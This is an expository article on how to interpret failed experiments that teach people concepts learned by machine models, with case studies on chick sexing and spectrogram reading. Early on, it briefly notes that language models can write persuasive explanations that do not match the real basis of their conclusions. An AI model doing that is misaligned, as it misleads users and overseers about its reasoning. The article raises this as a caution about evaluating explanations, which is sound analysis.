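# Unlearnable machine concepts and poor teaching: how to interpret a failure to teach people what a model has learned

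## What a failed teaching experiment can mean

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and they often sort their inputs by distinctions that no programmer wrote down. To find out whether people can learn such a distinction, researchers sometimes run a teaching experiment. They show volunteers examples with the machine's answers, let them practise, and then test them on new examples. If the volunteers do well, people can evidently learn at least part of what the machine learned. If they do badly, the distinction may be one that people can't learn, but it may also be that the pictures were too small, the lesson was too short or the examples were poorly chosen.

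Some writers treat teaching as the proper test of whether people can understand a machine's discovery. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the strongest evidence would come from scientists who, after lessons from the machine, could solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before. A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for such a test, because language models can write persuasive explanations that do not match the basis of their conclusions.

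### From a machine concept to a test score

A teaching experiment needs a definition of what is to be learned under which every answer is right or wrong. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation, keeping track of what each person already knows. The paper defines a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input or input-output pair, depends on some function of the machine. The function f takes an input x and an output y and returns a value c. The learner looks at x, and perhaps at y, and gives a guess ĉ, which the experimenter compares with c = f(x, y). The concept can be familiar, such as whether the model will refuse to answer a question, or foreign, such as whether neuron 1383 fires.

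Under this definition, the correct answer is whatever the machine computes, even when the machine is wrong about the world. If a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, a learner who answers "wolf" is correct. In this test, a learner understands a concept if they can predict it on new inputs. When nobody can query f, Kim and colleagues instead use a practical outcome, such as whether a chess player's rating rises after the lessons. They also concede that the border between human and machine concepts is blurred, because people partly set a model's standard for a good response through training and prompting.

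In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how an AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve had a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, among random ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap (a coloured overlay) marked the part of the curve that decided the class. The researchers used a rule they had written themselves instead of a real AI. The machine concept was therefore simulated, but they knew the right answer exactly and could control the display.

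The teaching set (the examples with their labels and explanations) consisted of 20 curves. In the training phase, participants guessed the class of each curve and then saw the AI's answer. They then completed 20 test trials without feedback. Half the curves in each phase belonged to each class, so the chance level, the score expected from guessing, was 0.50. The ceiling, the best attainable score, may have been somewhat below 1, because random fluctuations could hide a peak or valley even from someone who knew the rule.

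With accurate heatmaps, the mean score was 0.69, but few participants scored near it. Some did very well and others stayed near chance. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named peaks and valleys; nine named something else and two reported no pattern. People's own sense of having understood was no more reliable. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, whose mean scores were close to chance, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

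Whether such scores mean anything depends on the test items and the size of the lesson. The final test has to be a transfer test, which uses new items, because learners could pass a test on old items by remembering them. The lesson also has to be scaled to the task. *Becoming the Expert* (2015), a study of computer programs that choose images for teaching people visual categories, excluded all test images from the teaching pool and used three teaching images and ten test images for each class.

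A score above chance may not show that the teaching worked. Researchers who study image-recognition networks often show people images that activate an internal feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then ask which of two new images activates it more. Guessing should give a score of 50%. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which carried almost no information about the feature. People still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could rule out an answer by noticing what the feature was not about. A score of 58% on the first network would therefore be above chance but below what people reach with almost no teaching. When Colin and colleagues compared two published scores, 83% and 80%, with these baselines,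 the order of the two networks reversed.

### Five explanations of failure

More than half of the people who saw accurate heatmaps gave fewer than 16 correct answers, and Baer and colleagues could not explain why. A failure like this has at least five possible explanations, each listed below with an invented example.

- The learners cannot perceive the feature. A program sorts animal calls by a tone at 30 kilohertz, which is too high for human ears.
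- There were too few examples. The category depends on four features in combination, and the lesson consists of six pictures.
- The order was bad. The lesson opens with the exceptions, and the learners never notice the rule that covers everything else.
- The learner model was wrong, that is, the teacher had mistaken assumptions about how the learner turns examples into a belief. The teacher shows two red squares to convey "square", and the learner concludes "red".
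- The concept is beyond human learners. The label depends on a weighted sum of 4,000 pixel values, and no shorter description of it exists.

People can fail to learn a concept because of how the examples are presented. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) had 150 people sort new drawings into 18 classes after seeing three examples of each. The majority answer was correct 63% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing, so the lesson worked for most classes. But people routinely confused two classes that differed only in whether an edge was clean or fuzzy, which the neural networks distinguished well. A larger image might have removed the difficulty without changing the category.

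The number of examples in a teaching experiment depends partly on the learners' patience. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) tested teaching sequences on paid online volunteers. The researchers expected longer sequences to produce better scores but had to weigh this against the learners' attention span. Such experiments therefore tend to stop at a length that suits the volunteers, so a concept that needs ten times as many examples will look the same as one that no number of examples could teach.

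*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clean demonstration that the order of examples affects learning. In the study, 207 people in three groups learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone had 240 practice trials, and total exposure to each bug was the same in all three groups. When the exceptions were introduced gradually, 65.3% of participants ended up following both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44.4% when the mixture was constant and 19.4% when the exceptions were frequent at first and then faded out. A researcher who had run only the last version would have seen about four in five participants fail at a task that most people can learn when the exceptions are introduced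 gradually. Rubruck and colleagues think that early experience teaches learners to ignore some features, and that learners then find it hard to start using those features again. They cite earlier work in which people who had learned that colour was irrelevant went through hundreds of trials without noticing that it had begun to predict the answer.

A wrong learner model is harder to spot, because the examples can look excellent to the person or program that chose them. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), a trained program picked two lines to illustrate a category of line lengths, and 30 people then rated how likely other lines were to belong. They averaged only 18% accuracy, but that was better than the 8% averaged by another 30 people who saw randomly drawn examples. Many participants seem to have assumed that the category covered one continuous range when it covered two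 separate ones, so they rated the lengths in between as likely members. The correct answer was outside their hypothesis space, the set of rules a learner is able and willing to consider. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) measured how much this kind of mismatch matters by assigning 480 people to simulated teachers at six levels of agreement with the learner.

Learners can also apply a lesson too broadly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested lessons on a real machine concept, whether a language model will answer a given question wrongly. The lessons helped on some subjects, but people predicted worse afterwards on four others. For questions about moral scenarios, participants expected the model to fail on 16 questions before the lesson and on only three after it. They had probably learned that the model does well on a certain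 kind of question and wrongly included moral scenarios in that kind. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake this for a failure to learn anything.

Experiments can support the fifth explanation only indirectly, by making the other four implausible. How implausible those four become depends on how good the teaching was.

### What "unlearnable" has to specify

The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a strong version of the claim that something is beyond human minds. He holds that a type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property, as a dog's mind is closed to the properties of electrons. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for such a claim. The obstacle must lie in the mind rather than in something external, such as a galaxy's distance. It must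 hold in principle, so a lack of time, interest or resources does not count. Finally, the property must be completely inaccessible. A teaching experiment cannot establish cognitive closure, because it lasts from an hour to a few weeks and uses one set of materials, and lack of time is one of the first possible explanations for its failure.

In an experiment, "unlearnable" can only mean that people cannot learn a concept with a stated display, amount of practice and set of aids. Changing any of these can change the result. Baer and colleagues taught the same rule with four grades of heatmap, whose overlap with the decisive stretch of curve was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The mean scores were 0.690, 0.625, 0.544 and 0.525, respectively. With the two worst heatmaps, no participant got more than 75% of the test curves right, so the rule was close to unlearnable in those displays after 20 practice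 curves. With the best heatmap, 23 of 51 people learned to predict from the rule.

Whether people can learn a concept depends just as much on the aids they are allowed. Nobody can judge a weighted sum of 4,000 pixels by eye, but a patient person with the list of weights and a calculator can work it out. With enough time and paper, a person could do the same for a whole neural network. If people may use any aid and take unlimited time, they can work out the value of any machine concept whose function they can write down, so no such concept is unlearnable, whereas if they get one glance and no practice, almost every concept is. The word "unlearnable" therefore has no testable meaning unless these limits are stated, and without them two researchers can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a concept is unlearnable.

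Researchers also need to specify who has to learn the concept and how well. The group's mean score can be near chance even if one or two people understood it perfectly, and for some purposes one or two are enough.

Cognitive scientists have met a similar problem in comparing people with machines. They distinguish competence, the knowledge underlying a capacity, from performance, the behaviour an observer can record. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces this distinction to Noam Chomsky. A failed transfer test is evidence about performance, and whether it also reflects a limit on what people could learn depends on the conditions, which often differ between people and machines. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) states that a fair comparison requires both to face the task in a sufficiently comparable form. The forms differ too much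 when a network receives exact pixel values and a person looks at a small picture on a laptop.

### How much a failure or a success should change one's mind

The quality of the teaching enters the argument as a number. Let u be the probability, before the experiment, that the concept is unlearnable under the stated conditions. Let s be the teaching power, the probability that this teaching procedure would succeed if the concept were learnable. If the concept is unlearnable, the experiment fails (leaving flukes aside for the moment). If it is learnable, the experiment still fails with probability 1 − s. Bayes' rule then gives

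P(unlearnable | failure) = u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − s)).

If u = 0.3 and the teaching is weak, with s = 0.4, a failure raises the probability that the concept is unlearnable from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 42%. The concept is still more likely learnable than not. With s = 0.95, the same failure raises the probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 90%.

For a success one needs the false-positive rate, the probability that the experiment reports success although the concept is unlearnable. Suppose it is 5%. Then even with the weak teaching,

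P(unlearnable | success) = (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.05.

One success lowers the probability that the concept is unlearnable from 30% to 5%. This drop depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which will be higher than 5% if learners can pass the test by using a wrong cue. Allowing for the same 5% of false positives when teaching fails changes 0.42 to 0.40 and 0.90 to 0.89.

The comparison is easiest in odds, where a probability of 0.3 is 3 to 7. With s = 0.4, a failure multiplies the odds of unlearnability by about 1.7 and a success divides them by 8, so it takes about four independent failures to cancel one success. With s = 0.95, a failure multiplies the odds by 20 and a success divides them by 19, so the two carry nearly equal weight. The asymmetry therefore comes from weak or unproven teaching, and researchers who can show that their teaching is strong can justifiably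 treat a failure as serious evidence of unlearnability.

Experimenters cannot get the teaching power, s, from the failed result itself. They usually estimate it with a positive control, a task that people are known to be able to learn, run under the same procedure. The bug experiment gives an idea of how much a single choice can change s. If we treat the share of successful participants as s for one learner and again start from u = 0.3, a failure raises the probability of unlearnability to about 0.35 under the worst order and about 0.55 under the best.

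Veterinary epidemiologists use the same formula to decide whether a region is free of a disease after a round of negative tests. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the probability of freedom as (1 − P)/(1 − P × Se), where P is the prior probability of infection and Se is the sensitivity of the search. Substituting P = 1 − u and Se = s gives the expression above. The calculation assumes no false positives because someone follows up every positive result. Reports of successful teaching would benefit from the same follow-up.

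Years of negative findings can be weak evidence that something is absent. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of the search for poliovirus in Australia, five years of negative findings gave a 96.9% probability of freedom from infection at a prevalence of one case per 100,000 people, but only 56.5% at one case per million, where the monthly sensitivity was below 1%.

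Repeating a failed study strengthens a negative result only to the extent that the studies can fail for different reasons. Suppose a concept is learnable, but the teaching method has a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw, such as images too small to show the feature. The flaw would make every study fail, and without it each study would succeed 80% of the time. The first study then has a teaching power of 0.4, as before. Its failure makes the flaw more likely, so a second study with the same materials has a power of only about 0.13. The table starts from u = 0.3 and compares a series of such studies with one in which every study has an independent power of 0.4.

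| Failures in a row | P(unlearnable), independent studies | P(unlearnable), studies with the same possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The probability in the right-hand column never rises above 0.46, however many studies fail. Adding volunteers doesn't help either, because they all look at the same small images. If a second team enlarges the images, reorders the lesson or lets learners ask questions, its study could succeed where the first could not. If that study also fails, its failure is nearly as strong evidence as the first.

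## Day-old chicks: a task made hard by missing instruction

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch, because males lay no eggs but eat, take up room and disturb the hens. For most of the history of poultry farming nobody could do this, since outward signs of sex, such as the comb, appear only after about a month. According to Nishio (2019), three researchers in Chiba, Japan, found in 1924 that male chicks have a slight bump at the vent, the opening below the tail. A chick sexer squeezes the bird to empty its gut, turns the vent inside out and looks at the pinhead-sized bump. The job is difficult because many females have a bump too. Professionals still sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second.

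The skill was said to take years to learn, and Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked why. Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had seen pictures of the bump in male and female chicks reprinted in a textbook on perceptual learning. He puzzled over them on and off for almost two decades without finding what set the sexes apart. He and Shiffrar asked other psychologists who had studied the same figure, and all but one admitted that they couldn't see the difference either. The figure was of very little use for teaching the skill, even to people with professional knowledge of perception and as much time as they liked.

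### From an expert's eye to an instruction sheet

A newspaper profile led the researchers to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched and interviewed him while he sorted several hundred birds, then gave him a copy of the pictures and asked him to circle the critical area in each. He circled the bump, which sexers call the bead, among several larger folds and lobes. Once the researchers knew where to look, they found a simple difference in the bead's outline, which was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and Carlson agreed with the contrast when he saw a sketch of it.

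A convex outline looks convex from almost any angle, but apparent length and degree of curvature change with the viewpoint. Biederman and Shiffrar think people readily use contrasts that stay the same across viewpoints and are slow and inaccurate with those that change. If so, the chick pictures were difficult only because an untrained person could not tell which of the many lumps mattered.

The researchers explained where to look and what shapes to look for on one sheet. Readers were to find the two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above them. A male's bead would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Drawings showed examples of each. The researchers also noted that the male bead was usually, but not always, larger. The sheet took about a minute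 to read.

### The experiment

The novices were 36 students and faculty members from two American universities. They judged 18 pictures without feedback on their answers, knowing that half showed males. The Santa Cruz participants then read the sheet, while those from Buffalo received no instruction. Both groups then judged the same pictures again in a different order. (The paper describes the two groups as halves of the 36 but later gives the size of the uninstructed group as 16.) Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years of full-time work, also judged the pictures.

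The pictures came from a 1941 article by T. H. Canfield, who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult forms of the bead. Canfield also counted how often each form occurred among 10,000 chicks. The two most common male forms made up 64% of the males but only two of the nine male pictures, so Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated what the scores would be if each form were weighted by its frequency.

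| Who judged | All pictures counted equally | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Uninstructed novices, first test | 59.0% | not reported |
| Uninstructed novices, second test | 54.1% | not reported |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

### Agreement with the experts, picture by picture

The novices' accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% after instruction, but they may not have learned to use what the experts use. Males tend to have larger beads, so a novice might also have improved by comparing sizes more carefully. To check, Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of novices and the share of professionals who judged each picture correctly, then correlated the two shares across the pictures. A correlation of 1 means that the shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.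 The correlation rose from .21 before instruction to .82 after it.

Different cues lead to different mistakes. Before instruction, most novices took a prominent bead as a sign of a male, so they often misjudged males with small beads and females with large but concave ones. Someone who judges by the bead's outline can get those birds right but will fail on others. In one picture of a female, the bead looks convex from the camera's angle, and all five professionals called that bird a male.

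Equal accuracy doesn't show that two people are judging the pictures in the same way. Suppose an expert and a novice each get five of the 18 pictures wrong, so both score 72%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss about 1.4 of the same pictures on average (5 × 5 / 18), but if they use the same cue in the same way, they may miss the same five.

The low correlation before instruction probably did not come from random guessing. The uninstructed group's scores for each picture correlated at .87 between the first and second tests, which suggests that novices were following a cue of their own. After instruction, the Santa Cruz participants' scores were closer to the professionals' scores than to their own from a minute earlier, with which they correlated at .63.

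When the researchers split the five professionals at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at only .57. With two or three people in each group, one person's mistake changes a picture's score a lot. The usual correction for group size (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives a reliability of about .73 for all five together. The square root of that, .85, is roughly the highest correlation to expect from people who use exactly the professionals' cue, and the instructed novices came close to it. The estimates are rough because there were only 18 pictures. A standard 95% interval runs from about .57 to .93 for the correlation after instruction, and from about −.28 to .62 for the correlation before it.

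### Weak points in the design

The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so a difference between the universities could explain the result. That seems unlikely, because the groups began at almost the same level and then moved about 28 percentage points apart. A more serious flaw is that the Buffalo group had nothing to read. The Santa Cruz participants read a sheet that asked them to study the pictures carefully, so some of their gain could have come from extra effort. But extra effort with the old cue would not have made their mistakes more like those of the professionals. The study cannot separate the effects of the two parts of the lesson, where to look and what shape to look for, because nobody received only one of them.

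Participants never learned the right answers, so they could not memorise them, which makes using the same pictures twice less of a problem. But Biederman and Shiffrar had worked out their rule from these same pictures, with Carlson's circles on them, and a rule fitted to 18 pictures may do worse on others. A transfer test would have needed new pictures. A 1974 article in the magazine Mother Earth News, which drew on the methods of Lyle Scheline, a sexer with 22 years' experience, gives the rule some outside support. It described the male organ as a protruding bulb and the typical female as having a shallow depression, or a trace of swelling, in the same place.

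The same article helps explain why people with a minute's instruction outscored people with decades of practice. According to Mother Earth News, two in five females have a bulb at hatching, and it can be as large as a male's. But the male bulb is shiny and keeps its shape when the sexer exposes it, whereas the female bulb is dull, fades within seconds and gives way when touched. A photograph can't show the bulb fading or giving way. None of the professionals in the study had previously seen photographs of the bulb, and most had reservations about judging from them. Biederman and Shiffrar attribute about half of the gap between the professionals' 72% and their usual accuracy to the surplus of rare forms, and guess that the rest came from information missing in the pictures.

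Researchers sometimes treat expert performance as the ceiling for learners. Here that ceiling would have been too low, because the professionals scored 72%, 12 points below what the novices went on to achieve. The professionals had learned on live birds, and the test used a display that was new to them.

The novices had not become chick sexers, either. Forsyth warned Canadian poultry farmers in *Learning to Sex Chicks* (1934) that beginners cannot see the bump if they turn the vent out too little, and that the intestine covers everything if they turn it out too far. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could immediately match professionals at a hatchery.

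### Where the years went

The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and 3.3 years to reach their best level, which averaged 99.4%. By these estimates, the basic distinction takes months to learn rather than years. The estimates are recollections, but hatcheries kept careful records and paid by the number of birds correctly sexed.

The last few percentage points of accuracy mattered because mistakes were expensive. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each error. A sexer with 95% accuracy would lose 80 cents on every hundred birds, and would need about 97.2% to break even. Much of the remaining practice went into learning rare forms, which trainees had to wait to see. The two rarest forms in Canfield's count together made up 0.58% of males, so a trainee would see one of them about once in 345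 chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested, but did not test, that an album of such cases with the critical features marked could save much of that time.

Explicit teaching seems to have worked quickly long before their study. Forsyth taught a class of about 15 hatchery workers in 1934 and reported that after four days six of them were 90 to 95% accurate and the rest at least 80%. He was organising more such schools and had an interest in good results, but he also admitted he had doubted it could be done. Beeson (1934), in *Chick Sexing*, reached about 80% after two weeks of occasional practice with live chicks and an illustrated textbook. Some readers had heard that only a limited number of Japanese people, with some extra sense, could learn the method. Beeson replied that ordinary people could learn it, but that they needed a supply of chicks and steady practice.

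Most of the professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed half a century later had instead learned by sexing live birds while experts checked their decisions. None remembered being shown a simple diagram of the shapes. A trainee taught this way has to discover the cue while also learning to handle the bird, so a long apprenticeship is weak evidence that the distinction itself is hard to see.

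### Whether the experts know how they do it

The instruction sheet shows that the cues for sexing chicks can be put into words, although the skill has a reputation as one that its masters cannot explain. In the popular account given in *The mystery of expertise*, no professional could name the cues, so the teacher stood over the apprentice and said only yes or no until the apprentice had picked them up unconsciously. But written descriptions are nearly as old as the method. Nishio tells of Manabu Kojima, a poultry farmer who learned it in the 1920s, found that many females had doubtful bumps, and wrote a guide to the different forms and colours after examining 20,000 chicks.

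Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, accepts that sexers often cannot say how they reached a decision. One sexer he cites recalled a colleague saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." But Horsey denies that this makes the skill unusual, since people can't say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either. He argues that experts still rely on particular features without being aware of it, and his best evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. Yet when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower and then showed "rows", readers often said yes, apparently because they had turned the letters into sounds and heard "rose".

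That is an argument by analogy, since experiments on reading cannot show what a chick sexer sees. The item-by-item correlation supports it more directly for the pictures, because novices who deliberately applied a rule about outline made much the same mistakes as professionals who worked from experience. The professionals may also use other cues on live birds.

Horsey also suggests why looking at examples may teach so little. He thinks people learn cues automatically, but only from features they are paying attention to, so a lesson has to direct their attention first. This fits Biederman's long failure with the textbook figure. Directing attention is not always enough, though. In an experiment with coloured patches, people sometimes failed even after a teacher had pointed out the right feature.

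The sexers' claim not to know is most believable for the rare birds. The professionals told Biederman and Shiffrar that they looked at the bead but also matched chicks to remembered "types". One said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000. The outline of the bead doesn't help with some of these birds, and the useful feature depends on the type, so no single rule can cover them all. But Carlson could still circle the critical area in all 18 pictures, including one of a form he called "extra rare".

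## Speech spectrograms: called unreadable, then read

Reading speech spectrograms, which are pictures of spoken sound, was reputed to be even harder to learn than chick sexing, which was said to take years. In 1968 four speech researchers argued that people could never learn to read spectrograms, however long they trained, but about ten years later one man had learned to do it.

In a spectrogram, time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. The darkness of each point shows the energy of the sound at that frequency and moment. A vowel appears as a wide striped area with a few dark horizontal bands, the formants, which come from resonances in the mouth and throat. A stop consonant (b, p, d, t, g or k) appears as a gap while the speaker holds back the air, then a thin dark streak when the air escapes. A reader has to turn these shapes into phonemes, the units of sound that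 distinguish words, such as the b and p in "bat" and "pat".

The same phoneme looks different beside different neighbours, because speakers start moving their lips and tongue towards the next sound before they finish the present one. *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (Lamel, 1988) works through an example. The first streak in the spectrogram has energy at two frequencies, one almost three times the other, which is typical of sounds from the back of the mouth. The voice doesn't start until about 90 milliseconds later, so the sound is a k, not a g. The energy of a later k is at a lower frequency because the speaker's lips are already rounding for a w, and its timing would also fit a g. Lamel ends up with a short list of candidate sounds for each position, and "consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that fits.

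### The case against the eye

The telephone company Bell developed the spectrogram display in the 1940s so that deaf people could see speech, and Time reported in *Visible Speech* that a trained eye could easily read it. In *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms*, a 1990 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Gabrys reports that the first trainees learned common words from one speaker at about four an hour. The rate did not rise with practice, so the words they already knew did not help them learn new ones. At that pace, a vocabulary of 5,000 words would take about 1,250 hours, and the learner might have to start again with the next speaker.

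Alvin Liberman and three colleagues offered an explanation, which Liberman (1980) later summarised in *This Week's Citation Classic*. In their theory, one stretch of sound carries information about several successive phonemes at once, so nobody can cut the signal into pieces that each correspond to one phoneme, and a listener needs a special decoder to recover the phonemes. Haskins Laboratories, the institute behind much of this research, writes in its history, *Decades of Discovery*, that the theory placed the decoder in the left half of the brain.

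The 1968 article "Why are speech spectrograms hard to read?" applied the theory to sight. When a vowel is followed by a stop consonant, a viewer sees a wide dark object, a gap and a narrow dark object, and treats the two objects as separate. But part of what identifies the consonant is in the last stretch of the vowel, so the viewer divides the picture in the wrong place. Liberman and colleagues concluded that "no amount of training will cause an appropriate speech decoder to develop" for visual input (quoted in Gabrys).

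This claim is much stronger than the observation that nobody could yet read spectrograms fluently. It covers any amount of practice and, taken literally, every person, so one competent reader would refute it.

### Poor scores in the early 1970s

The first formal tests seemed to support the pessimists. In one of them, by Klatt and Stevens (1973) and listed by Lamel, two speech researchers read 19 English sentences through a window that showed 300 milliseconds at a time and moved across each sentence once. This made it hard to guess whole words. The readers fully identified 33% of the 658 segments (stretches of the picture that each belong to one phoneme) and at least partly identified 73%. But the window also kept them from comparing a sound with others by the same speaker, which readers normally do.

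Lindblom and Svensson (1973) showed spectrograms of complete Swedish sentences to groups of researchers and students, who identified roughly 40 to 50% of the segments. One experienced reader did far better and got 78% of the sentences right, although readers who see a whole sentence may work out unclear sounds from the surrounding words. When Svensson used sentences that made no sense, 14 readers averaged 38% and the best reached 51%.

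### Victor Zue

Victor Zue, a speech scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied spectrograms for an hour a day over several years. Gabrys puts his total practice at more than 2,000 hours, while Lamel's table of experiments lists 2,500 to 3,000. Cole, Rudnicky, Zue and Reddy (1980) tested him on 23 sentences with 499 segments and on 45 separate words, all spoken by two men. He could give up to three labels for each segment, and the researchers compared them with transcriptions by three trained phoneticians. One of his labels matched at least one phonetician's more than 85% of the time in the sentences and 93% of the time in the separate words.

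The scoring was generous, since Zue had up to three attempts and three answer keys, but luck cannot explain the result. English has about 40 phonemes, so three random labels would match a given phonetician's about 7.5% of the time. The phoneticians agreed with one another on only 85% of the segments, so even a perfect reader could not have matched all of them on every segment. In a later test with 25 words, Zue's first label was right for 82% of the segments.

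He might still have been guessing whole words from a few clear sounds. To remove that possibility in her own experiment, Lamel cut stop consonants out of sentences by 299 speakers, keeping only the sounds immediately around them. She gave the spectrograms to five readers, including Zue. Their average accuracy was between 73% and 82%, depending on the type of context, while chance was at most about 17%. Untrained listeners who heard the same kinds of fragments scored between 85% and 97%. On average, the readers scored about 10 percentage points lower than the listeners, who, on Liberman's theory, had the decoder that the readers lacked.

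### What one expert proves

Gabrys considers Liberman and colleagues refuted. They were certainly wrong if they meant that nobody could learn to identify phonemes by eye. Their sentence is still defensible if by "decoder" they meant something that works as quickly and effortlessly as listening. In a speed test on 11 sentences, Zue took about 12 seconds per segment at first and about 3 with practice. Even at the faster rate, he would need half a minute to read the ten phonemes of "consequence", which takes less than a second to say, so he could not have followed a conversation by reading spectrograms.

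Zue's success also does not show how many other people could learn to read spectrograms. He chose the task himself and had already written a doctoral thesis on the acoustics of stop consonants. People with less knowledge or patience might have given up. Estimating the share of people who can learn a skill requires a separate study of learners who did not select themselves.

Zue's two thousand hours amount to 50 weeks of full-time work. Few employers would pay for that, and no ordinary teaching experiment lasts nearly as long. But Zue had to discover the rules as well as learn them, and his successors could skip the discovery. Gabrys reports that he taught others to read spectrograms in about 40 hours.

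How well they read is another matter. Lamel's table allows a rough comparison of people with different amounts of practice.

| Readers | Practice | Material | Right on first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduate students, working as a group | 10 hours | 5 sentences | 51% |
| Ten people after a one-week course | 27 hours | 50 words | 40% |
| Stephanie Seneff, a researcher at MIT | 30–40 hours | 49 sentences | 64% |
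| Victor Zue | 2,500–3,000 hours | 25 words | 82% |

The table can't serve as a learning curve because the materials differ too much, but practice clearly helped within single studies. Seneff, who discussed each spectrogram with Zue after reading it, improved from 60% to 69% over her 49 sentences. In a 1974 study by Kuhn and McGuire, two researchers reading consonants between vowels improved from 75% to 90%.

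The first three rows would all count as failures if the standard were 80% accuracy, but too little practice may explain all three. The students' result also depends on the scoring method. They had taken a course with Zue at Boston University in 1978, and when they could name three candidates for each segment, the right one was among them 83% of the time. Zue scored 81% and 85% on sentences by a similar measure, although he may often have offered fewer than three labels. The students had apparently learned to narrow the choices but still lacked the skill to pick the right one.

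Zue's ability was probably not unique, given how well later readers did. A French researcher identified 70% of the consonants in sentences spoken by five men. In a 1987 study by Daly, ten people with more than 50 hours of practice read the names of letters, spoken one at a time, with 89% accuracy.

### Learning words instead of sounds

People can reach high scores much sooner on an easier task. Greene, Pisoni and Carrell (1984) taught eight novices to recognise 50 words as whole pictures. They began with four words from one speaker and added four more at a time over 22 sessions. After about 13 sessions the novices were learning new words with few errors, and by the end they recognised 95% of the set, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

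In transfer tests, accuracy fell to 76% with a new speaker and was 91% on another set from the original speaker. Gabrys describes this second set as a list of new words, but Lamel describes it as new recordings of the trained words. Lamel's version is more plausible, because people who had learned only whole words would have had little basis for naming new ones.

If so, the novices had learned to recognise particular words but not how to read new ones. The same seems true of the early trainees at Bell, since they gained words at a constant rate. More of the same practice would probably not have enabled either group to read unfamiliar sentences. Zue had studied the features of individual phonemes and how neighbouring sounds change them, which can be applied to any word. A report of a failed teaching experiment therefore needs to state what the learners practised as well as for how long.

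### Why the rules are hard to find

Gabrys tried to find out what makes spectrograms difficult by building a simplified version of the task. A computer drew artificial spectrograms of syllables such as "tek", and ten students spent up to four one-hour sessions naming the two consonants and the vowel. They saw the correct answer after every mistake, but nobody told them the rules, which were different for each pair of consonants:

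- b and p differed in texture, shape and width, so any of the three was enough.
- t and k differed only in the number of dark areas, two for t and one for k.
- d and g looked identical. Only the vowel beside them gave the answer, because next to a g its second and third bands curved towards each other and met.

Nine of the ten students learned to tell b from p, six learned t and k, and only two learned d and g. This fits the theory that people struggle when the evidence for one sound lies inside another. Yet eight of the students had noticed that the bands looked curved or straight, and several had tried to use this to identify the vowel.

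The first experiment could not separate the position of a cue from how noticeable it was, so Gabrys ran a second one with 48 students. Each picture again showed a vowel and a consonant, but the students gave only one answer for the whole picture. The size of one part narrowed the answer to two letters, and a second cue, in either the same part or the neighbouring one, decided between them. For one pair of letters, the second cue was the easily noticed curve in the vowel's bands. For the other, it was the less noticeable number of dark areas in the consonant. Gabrys had earlier asked 15 other people to circle the important parts of the pictures, and they circled the vowel's bands 98% of the time and the consonant's dark areas 76% of the time.

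The table gives the number of students who learned each rule within two hours.

| Deciding cue | In the same part as the size | In the neighbouring part |
|---|---|---|
| Curved or straight bands | 17 of 29 | 17 of 19 |
| Number of dark areas | 14 of 19 | 6 of 29 |

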